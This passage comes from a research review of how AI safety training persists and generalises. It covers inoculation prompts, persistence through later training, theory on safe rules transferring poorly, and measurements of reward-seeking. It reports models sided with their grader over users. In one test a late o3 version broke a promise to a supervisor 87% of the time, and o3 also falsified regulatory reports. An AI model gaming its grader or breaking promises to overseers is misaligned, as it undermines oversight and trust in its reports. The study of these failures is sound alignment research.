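| Written with reasoning, and with the reasoning kept | 3.1% |

Most of the improvement appeared even with the reasoning removed from the responses. Those responses still contained empty markers where the reasoning had been, and their final answers may have differed too. The reasoning text accounts for at most the drop from 6.3% to 3.1%, so the explanation it gives may matter less than the overall result suggests. The benefit was also weaker in Qwen3-32B.

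None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so they don't show how often Anthropic's version of inoculation leaves triggers behind. MacDiarmid's 75% to 90% reduction in misalignment doesn't show this either, because those tests left out the inoculation prompt. When MacDiarmid's team added the prompt to finished transcripts and used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, misalignment remained, especially on agent tasks.

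Changing the form of the inoculation may not stop later prompts from triggering bad behavior. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) attached a newly invented token to unsafe training material, and every tested system prompt containing the token raised misalignment. Negating the instruction often failed to prevent bad behavior. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes replacing the prompt with an add-on to the model's weights. Developers would remove the add-on before release, leaving no training phrase for a later prompt to resemble.

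### Lasting through later training

Some safety training holds up well when developers continue to train the model for other purposes. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used ToolEmu, a set of 144 agent tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks to increase a patient's dose of medicine without saying by how much. Before any new training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and changed the record. After safety training, it asked the user to confirm the amount.

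Plaut trained four open models on safety, on helpfulness, and on one after the other, using direct preference optimization. The share of the safety gain that survived helpfulness training was:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness alone)

Suppose that, on ToolEmu's scale from 0 to 3, a model scores 1.5 after helpfulness training alone, 2.5 after safety training alone, and 2.34 after both, with safety training first. The model then keeps 0.84 of the 1.00-point difference, so persistence is 84%. Plaut found an average of 84% at each of two training strengths, with individual models ranging from 64% to 105%. In the reverse order, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain survived safety training.

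This is good evidence against the idea that any further training quickly makes a model less safe. But it comes from one benchmark and one training method, and Plaut could not rule out that the helpfulness training was weak. Across all the training runs, models that became safer generally became less helpful, even when Plaut trained them for both at once.

Researchers measure persistence by training a model further and testing it on the same kind of task, and transfer by testing the same model on a different kind of task. Plaut's models faced new tasks after training, but these came from the same benchmark and involved the same kinds of risk. A high persistence score therefore doesn't establish whether the models would also be more careful about other risks, such as requests for dangerous information in chat.

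Before Plaut trained the four models, their developers had already given them safety training, yet all four scored poorly on these agent tasks, as did the 15 other open models Plaut tried. Any caution they had learned earlier did not reliably extend to this setting. But the caution Plaut then taught them in this setting lasted through another round of training.

Trained behavior can also carry over to new situations and still be easy to undo. In the shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues, GLM-4.5-Air was trained on documents about the charter, then on examples where following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the second stage with 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) favoring profit over the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, although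 in chat it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

The two studies are compatible because the later training differed. Plaut's helpfulness scores were almost unrelated to safety, so training on them did little to directly discourage caution. The 164 shipping examples, however, contradicted the charter. How long a fix lasts may therefore depend less on the amount of later training than on whether that training rewards the opposite behavior.

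Kutasov's team tested persistence and transfer together. They trained a smaller Claude model on documents about Anthropic's principles, continued with reinforcement learning, and then tested it on the agent scenarios, which the documents did not cover. The model still performed better than one not trained on the documents. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, so it reinforced the earlier training rather than working against it. OpenAI's tests of similar document training were less encouraging. As Jose and Stastny summarize them, the gains were largest on tests close to the documents and disappeared in more realistic settings or after further training in reasoning.

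## Why might safe behavior transfer less well than ability?

Models often handle a new kind of task competently but without the caution they learned on other tasks. The open models in Plaut's study, for example, could change a patient's record but didn't confirm an unclear dose. Perhaps the safe way to do a task is harder to work out from the task than an ordinary way of doing it. Or perhaps training teaches a model to give answers that score well, so it behaves safely only where the scoring rewards safety.

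### When a small change in the task changes the safe answer

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) argues for the first possibility. It measures a rule's difficulty by its Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the right answer per unit of change in the task.

Suppose a drone has to choose a cruising height for targets along a street. If it ignores safety, the right height is one-tenth of the distance to the target, so the rule's Lipschitz constant is 0.1. The safe rule is the same except near a tower, where the height climbs from 14 m for a target at 140 m to 64 m for one at 150 m, then falls to 16 m at 160 m. The steepest stretch rises 50 m over 10 m, so the safe rule's Lipschitz constant is 5.

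| Distance to target | In the training data? | Ordinary height | Safe height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | Yes | 10 m | 10 m |
| 150 m | No | 15 m | 64 m |
| 200 m | Yes | 20 m | 20 m |

A learner that draws a straight line between its training examples follows both rules correctly on the targets it has seen. At 150 m, it still follows the ordinary rule correctly but flies 49 m too low under the safe rule.

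More training examples would help, but learning the safe rule would take many more than learning the ordinary one. Suppose the drone copies the height of the nearest training target, and its height must never be off by more than 5 m. The ordinary rule then requires a training target within 50 m of every new target, while the safe rule requires one within 1 m. The safe rule therefore requires about 50 times as many examples if the targets lie along a street, and about 2,500 times as many if they are spread over a flat area.

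The Lipschitz constant can also exaggerate the difficulty, because it depends only on the steepest part of a rule. In this example, the straight-line learner chooses the right height for 80% of targets between 100 and 200 m. Some safety rules are also very flat, such as "Never reveal a password", which calls for the same behavior whatever the task.

### The theorem and its conditions

Slutzky and colleagues prove their result for a simple kind of control system, whose state is a list of numbers such as positions and speeds:

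next state = A × state + B × action + D × disturbance

A, B and D are fixed matrices. The task is another matrix, Q, which sets the penalty for each way the state can differ from zero. A fixed matrix R penalizes large actions. For each Q, control theory gives a matrix K that turns the current state into the best action.

The ordinary version of K gives the best average result when disturbances are random. The safe version gives the best result against the worst possible disturbances of a limited total size. "Safety" here therefore means coping with trouble, and the theorem doesn't cover forbidden actions. It compares how steeply the two versions of K change with the task:

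Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) × Lip(K_ordinary)

The bars denote how much a matrix can stretch a vector. The number α is at most 1, and it equals 1 when A, B and R have their most extreme effects in the same part of the system.

The proof requires the system to settle quickly without any control, which limits the size of ‖A‖. It also requires the matrices to be symmetric and to give the same product in any order, so that the problem splits into separate problems with one number each. A third, technical condition rules out certain zero values.

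If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ are all 1, the theorem applies when ‖A‖ is below about 0.26, and it guarantees that the safe rule is at least 1/(6‖A‖) times as steep as the ordinary one. This multiplier is about 3.3 when ‖A‖ is 0.05. When ‖A‖ is 0.2, it is only 0.83, so the theorem doesn't show that the safe rule is steeper.

The multiplier has no upper limit, but it becomes large partly because the ordinary problem becomes trivial. When ‖A‖ is very small, the system settles almost immediately on its own, so the ordinary controller does little whatever the task. The researchers' estimates of both Lipschitz constants in randomly chosen systems are more persuasive. The safe one was consistently larger, even in systems that did not meet the theorem's conditions.

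### Learning from safe and unsafe teachers

Slutzky and colleagues also trained students to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. They measured imitation error, which is how far the student's actions are from the teacher's in the same situation. The units differ between settings, so only comparisons within a setting are meaningful.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on tasks seen in training | Error on new tasks |
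|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Linear control | Unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Simulated drone | Safe (avoids banned areas) | 0.6 | 145 |
| Simulated drone | Safe (withstands outside forces) | 0.7 | 194 |
| Simulated drone | Unsafe | 0.3 | 25 |
| Customer management | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer management | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

In every setting, the safe teacher was much harder to imitate on new tasks. But ability didn't transfer well in the drone experiment either, since the error of the unsafe teacher's student rose from 0.3 to 25.

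The customer-management experiment is the most relevant to language models. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, learned from GPT-5.2 to create records and handle data through a text version of a web browser. The safe teacher's prompt added rules, such as telling the user before saving personal information and warning about invalid email addresses. On new tasks, the student's error rose by 57% after learning from the safe teacher and by 7% after learning from the unsafe one.

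However, the student's prompt included the task and the browsing history but not the safety rules, so the student had to infer those rules from examples. Developers can usually put such rules in an agent's prompt. Imitation error also doesn't measure how often the student acts unsafely, because a student may differ from its teacher in harmless ways.

The control theorem is useful mainly because it rules out poor training as the reason for the difference in difficulty. It assumes that the student matches its teacher perfectly on every training task. But the theorem is only indirect evidence about language models, which start with a great deal of knowledge from pretraining and often learn from rewards as well as demonstrations.

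A shared internal representation could remove much of the difficulty. If the drone received the height of the tallest obstacle on its route, the safe rule for every target would simply be to fly above that height. Similarly, if a model represents harm the same way across tasks, the rule for when to refuse can be simple in terms of that representation, even when it is not simple in terms of the request's wording. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for representations that simplify the rule in this way.

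Having the representation may not be enough for safe behavior to transfer, though. The models Rodríguez's team tested could still distinguish harmful requests once they had tools, but they refused far fewer of them.

### A model that aims to please its grader

During reinforcement learning, a model can earn high scores by doing what its developers want, or by working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Both strategies produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the second strategy reward-seeking and measures how it changes during training.

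*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives a blatant example of reward-seeking. A user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered "4".

A model may follow a grader's preferences without writing down any such reasoning, and it may recognize a preference stated in its prompt as a test. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed through fine-tuning:

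1. They wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite style.
2. They wrote a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They trained one copy of the model on each set and compared the code that the copies wrote.

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second uses it 30% of the time, the grader gap is 50 percentage points. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preferences more than users' preferences.

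Swapping both parties' preferences matters because when the documents gave only one party's preference, models tended to infer that the others would agree. A model that adopted the grader's style might then have been trying to help users, having inferred that they wanted the same style.

Højmark and colleagues tested four versions of o3 from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that built up its abilities and included no safety training. They used documents that set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly against all three. When the documents set users, leadership and the law against one another, how strongly the models sided with one over another changed comparatively little between versions. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply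 become better at learning from documents.

The most worrying result comes from a test of honesty in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but can't finish its coding task without it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing tasks and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want tasks finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
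|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Without any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewarded finishing, as if it already expected that reward. In a second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, the gap was again small in the early version and large in the late version.

These results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training. The documents about honesty described situations much like those in the promise test, so the effect may be weaker in less familiar settings. Even on coding style, the rise was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

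The method worked fairly well. The researchers trained three models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and the method usually identified which party a model was trained to please. It failed only for the model trained to please users, which still slightly favored the grader on three of four tests. The method also identified models that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward. The average grader gap on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points in GPT-OSS 120B, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

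The trend in o3 may not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and did not reproduce the trend. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, but the two studies aren't enough to tell.

### How a trait spreads during training

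Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a general account of why such traits spread. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies, such as seeking reward, that work across environments (the separate kinds of task used in training).

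The basic idea resembles natural selection. If responses that show a trait earn more reward than others, training makes them more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to study evolution. In simplified form:

change in a trait's average ≈ learning rate × covariance of the trait with reward

A further term covers changes in how strongly the same response shows the trait. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10% of its responses, and those responses succeed 80% of the time while the others succeed 60%. The covariance between reasoning about the grader and success is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.018. Because it is positive, this reasoning becomes more common, whether or not it caused the extra success.

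The researchers tested the equation on internal features of a model learning to solve school math problems. For the three features they plotted, the correlation with reward at the start of training predicted the direction in which each feature changed, but not the exact size or course of the change. The test covered only 20 training steps. It mainly tested the selection part of the equation, because the researchers held each response's trait score fixed.

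A toy model in *Physics of RL* (March 2026) makes the effect of variety easier to see. In it, a model can succeed in each environment by using a skill specific to that environment or by reasoning about reward. Both improve with practice, and practice in one environment can also help in others.

Suppose, as a simplified case with invented numbers, practice in one environment strengthens specific skills in every other environment 1% as much as in its own, and reward-seeking 10% as much. With 101 environments, each benefits from its own practice and from practice in the 100 others. Each gets 1/101 of the practice, so the total amount of training stays the same.

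| Number of environments | Progress of the specific skill in each | Progress of reward-seeking in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | (1 + 100 × 0.01) / 101 ≈ 0.02 | (1 + 100 × 0.10) / 101 ≈ 0.11 |

Reward-seeking and the specific skill improve equally fast with one environment. With 101, both improve more slowly, but reward-seeking improves more than five times as fast. In the toy model's simulations, enough variety in environments let reward-seeking become dominant even when it was very rare at the start. This result depended on assuming that reward-seeking earns more reward on average at first and transfers at least as well as the specific skills.

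Neither assumption is certain. A model usually still has to do the task well to please a grader, so reward-seeking may depend on the same specific skills it is supposed to replace. One reader also objected that the theoretical model leaves out how hard each strategy is to learn. *Physics of RL* calls its assumptions strong and unrealistic, and proposes experiments to measure the quantities directly.

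The argument also applies to good general strategies. Careful arithmetic works in many environments, and so does honesty when graders reward it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues more broadly that training may reinforce patterns of thought that are useful in more situations. Varied training could therefore strengthen both honesty and reward-seeking, and variety alone is no reason to expect honesty to become the stronger of the two.

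The grader's mistakes could determine whether training favors honesty or reward-seeking. Suppose the two strategies earn the same reward except on 2% of tasks, where the grader rewards a dishonest answer. Reward-seeking then has an average advantage of 0.02. If p is the share of responses that are reward-seeking, then in the simplest selection models log(p/(1 − p)) rises by the size of the advantage with each unit of training. For p to go from 1% to 50%, it must rise by about 4.6, which takes about 230 units. If the grader never makes such mistakes, reward-seeking has no advantage, although developers still couldn't tell the two strategies apart by their scores.

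### The order of training

What a model has already learned also affects which strategy later training strengthens. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in small neural networks that navigate mazes. They trained each network to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, and often retrained it on a different object. For each of more than 100 training sequences, they then placed the trained networks in mazes with unfamiliar pairs of objects and recorded which object each network reached first.

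The networks' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score based on some of a network's choices, and the scores predicted which object the network would prefer in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than color. Preferences from the first stage of training often lasted through the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have.

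When two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the network's preference for that feature, and the network learned less about the new feature. Brown and Young predict such effects by simulating a few numbers that represent how much the network values each feature, and adjusting them step by step to increase the reward in each stage.

A simplified version shows why the shared feature has more influence. Suppose a network gives an object one value for its color and another for its shape, and reliably goes to the object when the two add up to 3. Suppose also that training changes both values equally.

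| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Red cross first | 1.5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 2.25 | 0.75 |

After learning about the red cross, the network already assigns some value to red, so it needs to learn only half as much about red diamonds. It again splits the new learning between color and shape, so red gains more value and diamond ends up with half the value it would otherwise have had.

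By the same logic, honesty training might mostly make a language model that already seeks reward better at getting it, while strengthening honesty in a model that already values it. This is speculative, since the networks were trained only on mazes and had no knowledge from pretraining. But it gives developers a reason to test the same honesty training before and after the main reinforcement learning, as Son's team did with two kinds of refusal.

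### How to tell a difficult rule from the wrong aim

If safe behavior is hard to predict from the task, training on some tasks should leave mistakes on others. If the model is seeking reward, what it learns may transfer widely, but it will be safe only when it expects safety to earn reward. The two explanations therefore predict different results on new tasks:

| Test | If the safe rule is difficult | If the model seeks reward |
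|---|---|---|
| Change what the model believes the grader rewards | Little change in safety | Safety rises or falls with the belief |
| Look at the kinds of mistake | Both reckless and needlessly cautious | Mostly in the direction the model expects to score well |
| Add more varied safety training | Fewer mistakes, especially on tasks like the new examples | Better test scores, but still a large grader gap |

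The last test matters because more varied safety training helped in Anthropic's experiments, and better scores alone would fit either explanation.

Each explanation fits a case that the other can't explain. The students in Slutzky's experiments learned only by imitation and never received a reward, so reward-seeking can't explain why they had more trouble with the safe teacher. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but only 13% of the time when it believed the opposite. A difficult rule can't explain the lower rate, because the model was clearly able to keep its promise.

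One model could also have both problems. Researchers could find tasks on which a safety-trained model still fails and then repeat the experiment with contrasting documents. They would need a comparison that doesn't involve the grader, because documents about honesty can make a model more honest regardless of what they teach it about the grader. Both sets of documents made the early version of o3 break fewer promises.

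The model that Jagadeesh and colleagues trained on beneficial traits would be a good one to test, because it improved on so many kinds of task. If it stayed honest after learning that its grader preferred finished work, that would be much better evidence of a general intent than its test scores. If it became dishonest, the training would have spread a habit of pleasing the grader across tasks at least as much as a habit of telling the truth.
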